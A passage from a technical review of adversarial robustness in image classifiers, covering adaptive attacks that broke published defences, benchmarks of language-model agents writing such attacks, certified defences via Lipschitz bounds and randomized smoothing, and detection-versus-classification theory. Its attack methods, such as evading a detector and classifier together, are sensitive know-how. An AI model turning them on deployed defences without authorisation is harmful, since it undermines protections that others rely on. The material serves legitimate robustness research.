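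The reported robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without any adversarial training. The perturbations also made sense to people. Optimising a blank image towards "cat" produced cat-like features. Robust networks often behave this way, and the result suggested that an attacker could follow the gradients successfully.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the public code and first reproduced its robustness under AutoAttack. With their own adaptive attacks, they then measured:

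| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Robust accuracy under adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 47.9% | 13.6% |

Plots of the loss near an image showed sharp spikes that changed with the random noise, and fixing the noise made the surface much smoother. CrossMax also masked gradients. The researchers replaced it with a plain average in a copy of the network, searched for adversarial images on that copy, and then tested those images on the real defence. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 54.0% to 32.6%.

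A test that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed would have revealed earlier that the original attack was too weak. Zhang and colleagues ran this test by retraining the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack succeeded in only 60% of these cases, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence that the defence worked.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the first version of the re-evaluation allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the budget. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Zhang and colleagues corrected the bug, then published the figures above.

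Fort argued that the defence keeps non-trivial robustness within the proper budget and that many successful perturbations agree with human perception. Around 11% is more than an ordinary network achieves, though it is uncertain by a few percentage points because only 100 images were tested, and it is a small fraction of the original claim. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust networks commonly have gradients that make sense to people, but that such gradients don't show that a network is robust. ME-Net had also produced them, yet it had little robustness.

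### Language-model agents as evaluators

When a careful attack takes experts days, one remedy is to automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents can break defences on their own. An agent receives a defence's description and code, and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples.

The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, the latter rewritten to be simple and easy to analyse. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025, preprint) narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 diverse defences with public code. They could not get most of these to run after a few hours of work, often because the software was outdated or instructions were missing, which left 46 papers.

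| Attacker | Textbook-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

The textbook-style versions implement ideas from the same literature, so the state of the code probably explains much of the gap between the agents' results on them and on the real defences. Sonnet 3.5 nearly matched Opus 4 on the simple versions but broke fewer than half as many real ones. A defence that survived the agents may therefore have been robust, or only badly documented. Some implementations are also simplified or badly tuned, so breaking one isn't conclusive evidence against the underlying method, according to the preprint.

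These results are for models available by mid-2025, and stronger models have appeared since. At 37%, the agents tested were still far from making adaptive evaluation routine. Better agents could do so, which would contradict the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate it.

### Impossible to correct, or badly tested?

The *AutoAdvExBench* preprint reports that, by 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. One explanation is that the designers tested their defences badly. Tramèr and colleagues take this view, and they explicitly avoid claiming that the techniques have no merit. A failed defence shows that one system still makes errors, but it is no evidence that another system must. The mathematical results don't rule out a robust classifier at the usual perturbation budgets either. Zhang and colleagues also note that both standard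 and fast adversarial training revived approaches that other researchers had wrongly abandoned.

The failures of the 22 methods in the studies of 2018 and 2020 are weaker evidence against defences in general than they appear, because those methods were not a random sample of the defences that had been tried. Suppose 100 groups each propose a defence. Ten of the defences raise robust accuracy by five points, and ten others mask gradients and appear to raise it by forty. If the tests are weak, the ten that mask gradients get the attention. Later evaluators pick the impressive claims to examine, find that all ten fail, and may never look at the ten that worked a little.

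Weak testing explains why the claims were too high, but not why so little robustness remained after proper tests. The defences used compression, randomness, ensembles, new loss functions and generative models. If errors were easy to correct, some of these ideas should have moved the decision boundary a long way, even though their designers measured it badly. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined gave no improvement over the networks they started from. Combining a new idea with adversarial training usually gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

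Correcting adversarial errors appears hard, but it is possible for some images. Adversarial training and, to a lesser extent, diffusion purifiers have kept substantial robustness under attacks that reduced the robustness of other defences to almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues recognise three approaches that have achieved robustness, namely adversarial training, certification and randomised smoothing, and the last two come with mathematical guarantees. They had hoped the multi-resolution ensemble might be a fourth.

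## Smoothing the network to guarantee its predictions

Certified defences limit how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes, so they can rule out even errors that no attack has found.

### From a limited slope to a proof

Let g be the gap between the two highest scores at an image, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between those scores. The gap shrinks by at most L per unit of distance, so it stays above zero, and the label stays the same, within this distance:

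certified radius = g / L

If the same L holds for every rival class, the closest rival gives the smallest radius, so one division covers them all.

Researchers usually bound how much the whole list of scores can change. In a 1-Lipschitz network, changing the image by a distance of 1 moves the list by at most 1. One score can rise while another falls, so their difference can change by up to √2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, therefore divides the gap between the top two scores by √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant to get a distance within which the prediction can't change.

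Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives "cat" the highest score, 2.0, and "dog" the next highest, 1.2. The gap is 0.8, and the difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, or about 1.41. The certified radius is therefore 0.8 / 1.41 = 0.57, which is larger than the l2 limit of 0.5 usually used for CIFAR-10. A network with a gap of 16 would have a certified radius of only 0.16 if the Lipschitz constant of its score difference were 100. Computing either radius takes a single run of the network, and no attack that stays within the radius can change the prediction.

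### Bounding a whole network

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, so the usual substitute is an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. In the l2 norm, the constant of a layer of weighted sums is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, so it doesn't change the product.

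The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the network's steepest slope. In the XOR network, the first layer has a spectral norm of 2 and the output layer has a norm of √5, or 2.24, so the product is 4.47. The steepest slope of the output is √2, or 1.41. At (0, 0), where the output is 0.5 below the threshold, the product certifies a radius of 0.11, but the boundary is 0.35 away.

The product assumes that each layer stretches its input in the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. In the XOR network, the first layer always pushes both hidden units the same way, but the output changes most when they move in opposite directions. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives another reason, which is that the product holds for any activation function with a constant of 1, so it doesn't use the fact that the slope of ReLU is always between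 0 and 1.

These losses multiply with depth. For AlexNet, an early deep classifier for ImageNet, the product is about 36 million. A more careful method in the 2018 paper lowered the estimate to 5.45 million. With that estimate, even a gap of 100 would certify a radius of only 0.00002.

Designers therefore build networks for which the product is nearly exact. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so it has a constant of 1 and stretches no direction more than another. An ordinary gradient step would destroy this property. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, preserve it by multiplying the weight matrix W by a small rotation:

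new W = W exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A

The matrix A comes from the gradient, and the exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation. Because A is small, a few terms of the power series approximate the exponential well enough, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

The nonlinear units must also preserve length. ReLU doesn't, because it replaces negative values with zero. Hu and colleagues take the absolute value of some of the numbers in each layer and leave the rest unchanged, which folds the space without stretching it. A network can therefore be strongly nonlinear and still have a small Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, taking the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers gave slightly higher clean and certified accuracy than doing so for half or all of them.

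A small Lipschitz constant doesn't help if the gap between the top two scores is also small. Dividing every score by 100 shrinks the constant and the gap by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. Training therefore has to widen the gap relative to the constant. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) does this by requiring a gap large enough to certify a chosen radius. If that radius is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which gives every image the same label.

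### Averaging over random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that builds a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier's answers on noisy images, without bounding the layers. The method certifies an image as follows.

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let the base classifier label them. The commonest label, A, is the candidate.
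2. Label 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound, pA, on the probability of that label. The procedure allows a 0.1% chance that the true probability is lower. Any other label then has a probability of at most pB = 1 − pA.
4. Abstain if pA is one half or less. Otherwise, return label A with the radius R:

R = (σ / 2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

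Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the worst base classifier that still gives label A to 99% of the noisy copies. This classifier is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation and 2.33σ, or 1.16, from the image. If the attacker moves the image by 1 towards the boundary, the remaining distance is 0.16 and label A still gets 63% of the votes. Label A loses its majority only if the image moves by more than 1.16. Any other base classifier with the same probabilities gives label A at least as many votes after the same move, however steep or curved its scores are.

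This again divides a gap by a slope. Averaging over noise ensures that Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the difference between two labels' values changes by at most 2/σ per unit. In the example, the gap is 4.65 and the slope is at most 4, which again gives 1.16. More noise lowers the slope, but it also makes the image harder to recognise.

Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ, because pA is only about 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds.

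### What the guarantee is worth per pixel

An attacker who changes each of d values by ε produces a perturbation of length ε√d. An l2 radius R therefore guarantees the label against changes of up to R/√d in every value:

32 × 32 colour image: 1.16 / √3,072 = 0.021, or about 5.3/255

224 × 224 colour image: 1.16 / √150,528 = 0.003, or about 0.8/255

Both fall short of the usual perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Certifying 4/255 for an ImageNet image requires an l2 radius of 6.1. To certify that radius, even with σ = 1, about 12 billion noisy copies would all have to get the same label.

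Another kind of noise would help little. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider every symmetric, continuous distribution that adds independent noise of variance σ² to each value. If the certificate uses only pA and pB, they prove:

l-infinity radius ≤ σ / (2√2 √d) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

With the same σ, pA and pB as before, the limit is about 16/255 for the small image and 2.3/255 for the large one. Both are roughly three times what Gaussian noise certifies, but the limit still falls in proportion to 1/√d.

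The proof applies the arithmetic of the linear explanation to a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values. The noise changes the sum by about σ√d, but an attacker who raises every value by ε changes it by εd, so the attack succeeds once ε is of order σ/√d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that noise is independent across pixels. For a fixed gap between the two highest class scores, any distribution that certifies an l-infinity radius ε for every base classifier needs noise of order ε√d in 99% of the pixel values, where d is the number of pixel values. As d grows, the noise must eventually overwhelm the image.

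Larger photographs tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. With σ = 3.5, a 224 × 224 image could get the same 5.3/255 guarantee as the small one. Averaging each block of 7 × 7 pixels would reduce the noise to 0.5 and shrink the image to 32 × 32 pixels. The classifier can therefore keep its guarantee per pixel, but it loses most of the detail that the higher resolution provides.

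The dimension limits apply only to what smoothing can prove from two probabilities, so the smoothed classifier may still be correct just outside the certified radius. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) shows that these certificates ignore how the decision boundary curves near the image. It proves that probing the boundary with several noise distributions could bring the certificate as close as desired to the best possible one, though this may take more computation.

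### Removing the noise before classification

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images because it has never seen any. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, and Salman and colleagues later put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and trains nothing new. The smoothing theorem still applies because it makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can count as one. DiffPure also combines a diffusion model with a classifier, but without a proof of robustness.

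As in DiffPure, α sets the diffusion model's noise level. The defence only has to choose the value that matches the smoothing noise:

σ² = (1 − α) / α

The method then runs the denoising model once instead of removing the noise in many small steps. One step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image. The usual many-step process adds new noise and can produce sharp details that belong to another class.

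The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each method uses the noise level that works best at each radius, and the last column shows the clean accuracy that remains at the noise level chosen for diffusion denoising.

| l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier smoothing method | Diffusion denoising | Clean accuracy with diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
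| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

Diffusion denoising helps a lot at small radii but not at large ones, where too little of the image is left for the denoiser to use. The radii are also small when spread across all the pixels. Changing every value in such a photograph by one step out of 255 is a change of length 1.52, which is larger than the radius the 71.1% figure covers.

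Part of the gain comes from diffusion models being trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise of σ = 0.5 and another on the full range. They then used each to remove σ = 0.5 noise from CIFAR-10 images. A standard classifier labelled 60.1% of the resulting images correctly with the specialised denoiser and 72.3% with the general one.

Later methods raised the scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, report 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, up from a previous best of 36.0%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that diffusion models misjudge the added noise, which distorts the images. Its method trains the classifier to withstand this distortion, and the paper claims the best l2 results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

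Hu and colleagues report the best scores of early 2026 among networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. The table compares these scores with those of diffusion denoising from 2022. The last column shows the change that each radius allows in every colour value.

| Dataset | Method | l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.6/255 |
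| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.9/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 91.2% | 65.5% | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.1/255 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.7/255 |
| ImageNet | Diffusion denoising | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 0.7/255 |

Smoothing is well ahead on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it certifies more images at a larger radius, but its classifier had first trained on a much larger collection of photographs. All of these radii, converted to a change per value, are far below the usual l-infinity budgets.

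Smoothing can certify an image wrongly, with a probability of up to about 0.1%, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical. Lowering this probability to one in a million reduces the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify only slightly, from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Hu and colleagues also object to the amount of computation, which is harder to answer because each smoothing certificate needs thousands of runs of the network, compared with one for a Lipschitz certificate.

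### Whether smoothness costs representational power

Random noise limits what a smoothed classifier can represent. Suppose that, along a single measurement, one class occupies an interval of width 0.5 and another class surrounds it on both sides. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of even the interval's midpoint stay inside it only 38% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore never predicts the inner class, even if the base classifier is perfect.

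*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) notes that smoothing can introduce errors into a classifier that had none on its training data. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove that smoothing shrinks decision regions, which makes accuracy uneven across classes, and that training on noisy images doesn't necessarily prevent this. On ImageNet, the classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate without noise, but 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% accurate when the noise's standard deviation was 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

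Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant excludes no decision boundary. Every ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same labels everywhere. The rescaled network therefore has the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples.

The best 1-Lipschitz function for a given boundary outputs the distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, however jagged the boundary is, and the certified radius equals the true distance. In one experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network learned random labels for CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy, so the constraint did not stop it from fitting an extremely complicated boundary.

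A useful certificate still needs a wide gap, and the training loss determines how much the network values it. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1 and a score f(x), the usual loss is:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−τ y f(x)))

The temperature τ is normally 1. Training can make this loss arbitrarily small in an unconstrained network by scaling up the scores, which increases the network's Lipschitz constant without limit. A 1-Lipschitz network can't scale up its scores this way, so the choice of τ matters. In a made-up example with ten images, classifier A gets nine right by a margin of 0.5 and one wrong by 0.1, while classifier B gets all ten right by 0.2.

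| | Accuracy | Average loss, τ = 1 | Average loss, τ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Classifier B | 100% | 0.60 | 0.00005 |

Training prefers A, which has wide gaps and one mistake, when τ = 1, but it prefers B when τ = 50. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default temperature for the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. After they tuned the loss, a small network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tuning the loss also traded clean accuracy against robustness, so it lets the designer choose a compromise between the two but doesn't remove the conflict.

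*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also found that accuracy can improve even when loss rises. On MNIST, constraining a network reduced its Lipschitz bound from 140.6 to 10.3 and raised its training loss from 0.10 to 0.20, but its test accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.8%.

Lipschitz-constrained networks also need more training data. Béthune and colleagues found that a network trained with a higher temperature, which lets it fit more complicated boundaries, needs more images to generalise. Hu and colleagues added synthetic images to the CIFAR-10 training set and kept the network at 256 million parameters. Clean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. The smaller training set, rather than the Lipschitz constraint, had caused much of the shortfall in accuracy.

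The constraint can still hinder a network of fixed size. *LiST* (2026) argues that rigid Lipschitz limits often prevent networks from producing the wide gaps that certification needs. This is compatible with the theorem of Béthune and colleagues, which guarantees that a suitable function exists but does not specify how large a network must be to compute it with a wide gap. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making a 32-layer network four times as wide. As the law of robustness suggests, smoothness seems to require a larger network rather than one with less nonlinearity.

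## Detecting adversarial inputs instead of classifying them

Certified and adversarially trained networks have to label altered images correctly. A detector can reject an altered image instead, so it only has to flag the alteration, not identify what the image originally showed.

The weak-feature example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how this can help. For one class, the average of the 10,000 features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and a simple classifier uses only the sign of this average. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.03 moves the mean to zero, so the classifier mislabels half of the attacked inputs. If the designer adds a rule that rejects any input whose average is within 0.01 of zero, the system still labels 97.7% of unaltered inputs correctly, and the attack produces an accepted wrong label for only 16% of inputs. But the rule is almost useless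 against the shift of 0.06 used in the original example.

An image counts towards robust accuracy with rejection if the system labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every allowed perturbation, either gives the right label or rejects the input. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### Ten ways to spot an altered image

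Carlini and Wagner collected ten detectors from seven papers and tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. Three of the detectors use a neural network that learns to recognise adversarial examples made in advance. Five rely on statistics of the pixels or of the classifier's hidden layers. Several of these use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes images by the directions along which they vary, ordered from most to least variation.

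The other two test whether the prediction is stable. One blurs the image before classifying it. The other uses dropout, which switches off some of the network's units at random, and measures how much the output F(x) varies between runs:

uncertainty = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

The uncertainty is zero if every run gives the same class probabilities. The designers expected adversarial examples to have less stable predictions than ordinary images.

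Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first is unaware of the detector, the second knows its design and training method but not the trained detector, and the third knows everything, including its weights. They measured robustness by the average l2 length of the perturbation needed to make the system accept an image as a chosen wrong class.

| Detector | Result against a fully informed attacker |
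|---|---|
| Extra output class for adversarial examples | Length rises from 2.05 to 2.26 on MNIST |
| Separate network that examines the image | Length rises from 2.05 to 2.31 on MNIST |
| Separate network that examines hidden layers | Length rises from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
| PCA of the pixels | Fails if the attacker leaves the last components unchanged |
| Classifier restricted to the leading components | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
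| PCA of hidden layers | Already fails against an unaware attacker |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Already fails against an unaware attacker |
| Density of similar training images in the last hidden layer | Length rises from 2.05 to 3.81 on MNIST, but fails on CIFAR-10 against an unaware attacker |
| Uncertainty under dropout | Length rises from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10 |
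| Blurring | No increase |

Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. Adversarial MNIST digits differed from ordinary ones in their last principal components only because the attack had made the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero, slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, the difference disappeared. The density detector did worse than chance there, because 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical of their predicted class than the original images did.

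Dropout was the only defence that Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken". It caught 95% of the adversarial examples that an unaware attacker made on CIFAR-10, and still caught 60% when a straightforward attack targeted the classifier and detector together. Carlini and Wagner then searched for perturbations that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with different units randomly dropped, and 98% of these succeeded. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were still imperceptible.

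### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

The networks that were supposed to recognise adversarial examples were among the easiest detectors to evade. Let D(x) be a detector's score, positive if it judges the image to be altered. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier by adding one more class:

score of the extra class = (D(x) + 1) × highest ordinary class score

If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D(x) is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and the system rejects the image. If D(x) is −0.2, the extra class scores 8 and the system accepts it. The attacker now faces an ordinary classifier with eleven classes instead of ten, and can run a standard attack to give one of the wrong classes the highest score.

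Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network with an extra class on each half. They attacked one network and tested the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average perturbation length of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for networks without the defence.

Recent papers, including *GraphRectify* (2026) and *USAD* (2026), test their detectors against attacks that aim to fool the detector and the classifier together. In *USAD*, the attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the statistic that the detector uses. Such tests matter because standard attacks can make a defence look much more robust than it is. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network with rejection kept 59.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 45.8% under an attack that also tried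 to avoid rejection. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detection can remain as difficult as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2, with no greater error on either clean or attacked images. The classifier labels an input z as follows.

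1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search within ε/2 of z for any input that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

To see why this works, take an image x on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and let z be an altered version within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, the label is right, because z is well within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search must find something, since x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input, x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from the original:

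distance from x to x′ ≤ distance from x to z + distance from z to x′ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector gives no wrong label within ε of x, so the label of x′ is also right.

A made-up detector for a single pixel value shows why the distance has to be halved. It labels values up to 102 "cat", rejects 103 to 108, and labels values of 109 and above "dog". For a cat image at 100, the detector is robust to changes of up to 8. If the attacker raises the value to 104, the search covers 100 to 108 and finds only "cat", but if the attacker raises it to 106, the search covers 102 to 110 and could find either label.

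Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Any one or two errors in 000 produce an invalid message, so the receiver notices them. But choosing the nearest valid message corrects only one error, because two errors can turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111. This code detects twice as many errors as it corrects.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on z and rejects z if any input within ε/2 gets a different label. Suppose it accepts some z within ε of an image x on which the classifier is robust. The midpoint between x and z lies within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust on x, and gives z the same label because the detector accepted z, so z is also labeled correctly.

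Converting a robust classifier into a detector lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects unaltered images that lie near the decision boundary. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. A detector built from it for perturbations of up to 16/255 would label at most 75.28% of unaltered images correctly.

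### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published results were plausible. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector that reaches 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best classifier trained without extra data then reached about 79%. Readers would have been suspicious of a claim to beat that classifier by 11 points, but they might not have questioned the equivalent claim about a detector.

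He examined 14 published detectors. Where the designers had not reported robust accuracy with rejection, he calculated a lower bound from their other results:

accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (clean error + share of clean images rejected + share of attacks missed)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, rejected up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks, so the bound was 56%. The table compares some of the claims with the best classifiers of the time at half the distance.

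| Dataset | Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Budget for the implied classifier | Best classifier at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 96% | 2/255 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | 80% | 13/255 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.9 | 75% | l2, 1.45 | 30% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 5/255 | 30% |
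| ImageNet | 26/255 | 7% | 13/255 | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, at least one claim implied a better classifier than any then known. Tramèr describes these classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of them, but the margin was only 2 points for one ImageNet detector and 7 for a CIFAR-10 detector. At the other extreme, the claim for an MNIST detector was 74% at an l2 distance of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

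Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about every possible attack. Some designers may have intended a weaker claim. Attackers had already broken several of the 14 detectors by the time he published his check.

Classifiers are still less accurate than the largest of these claims imply on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on 500 million mostly synthetic samples, and the best of the 98 models in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28% at 8/255. A model's robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, so all these models remain below the implied 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255.

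These classifiers also can't match the claim of 96% at 2/255, since none has a clean accuracy above about 95.2%. That comparison is less conclusive, because a network trained specifically for 2/255 might lose less clean accuracy. Classifiers may now exceed the smallest claims, such as 7% on ImageNet at 13/255, but RobustBench doesn't test at those budgets.

### What the theorem leaves open

The constructed classifier is too slow to run on a deep network, because it has to find an accepted input near z, which is an intractable optimisation problem. A practical detector could therefore be robust without yielding a practical robust classifier.

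Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising. The construction uses the trained detector as it is, so it needs no additional training data, and there is evidence that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. For example, Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies even to a learner with unlimited computation. Tramèr acknowledges that he cannot rule out that extra computation could make classifiers more robust.

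Results for certified systems closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% accuracy at 8/255, while a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. The detector reached 32% at 16/255, and the classifier reached 33% at 8/255. The detector was efficient, so in this case rejection let a practical system handle perturbations twice as large with nearly the same accuracy.

If no classifier can combine a certain clean accuracy with a certain robust accuracy at distance ε, no detector can combine them at 2ε. Tramèr's paper applies this result to the trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues but gives the detector's distance as ε/2, which the theorem doesn't support. The averaging detector described earlier is a counterexample. For a clean accuracy of 97.7%, the formula of Tsipras and colleagues limits classifiers to 43% robust accuracy at a shift of 0.06, but the detector achieves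 84% at a shift of 0.03.

Computational hardness results for robust classification do not carry over to detection. In the problem constructed by Bubeck and colleagues, an efficient robust detector would imply only that an inefficient robust classifier exists, which their result allows. Detection could therefore be easy on problems where robust classification is impossible in practice. The theorem also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, does not obey it.

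### Building detectors from robust classifiers

The converse, building a detector from a robust classifier, has proved more useful in practice because PGD can approximate the required search for a nearby input with a different label. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) starts with an adversarially trained classifier and runs ten steps of PGD from each input. The system rejects the input if the attack changes the label within a small radius. For CIFAR-10, this radius was about 1.4/255, chosen so that the system rejected about 5% of the clean images it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

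Against attacks designed for this defence, robust accuracy with rejection was 57.1% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The same classifier reached 50.0% when it rejected low-confidence inputs instead. At 16/255, twice the budget used in training, the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%. Checking the neighbourhood of an input therefore works better than relying on the network's confidence, but the improvement is far smaller than those reported for many earlier detectors.

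Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combine rejection with transduction, in which the defender continues training on the unlabelled test images after the attacker has altered them. Earlier theory for transduction alone assumed a classifier robust at 2ε to guarantee robustness at ε. With rejection, a classifier robust at 2ε/3 is enough, so the same separation between classes allows perturbations three times as large. The guarantee applies only if the algorithm finds a model that meets its conditions, and it may not find one.

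Their practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 63.4% for rejection alone and 54.1% for the best method that used only transduction. Part of the advantage may come from the defender training the final network after the attack, which forces the attacker to develop the attack on substitute networks. The defender also has to retrain the network for new test images.

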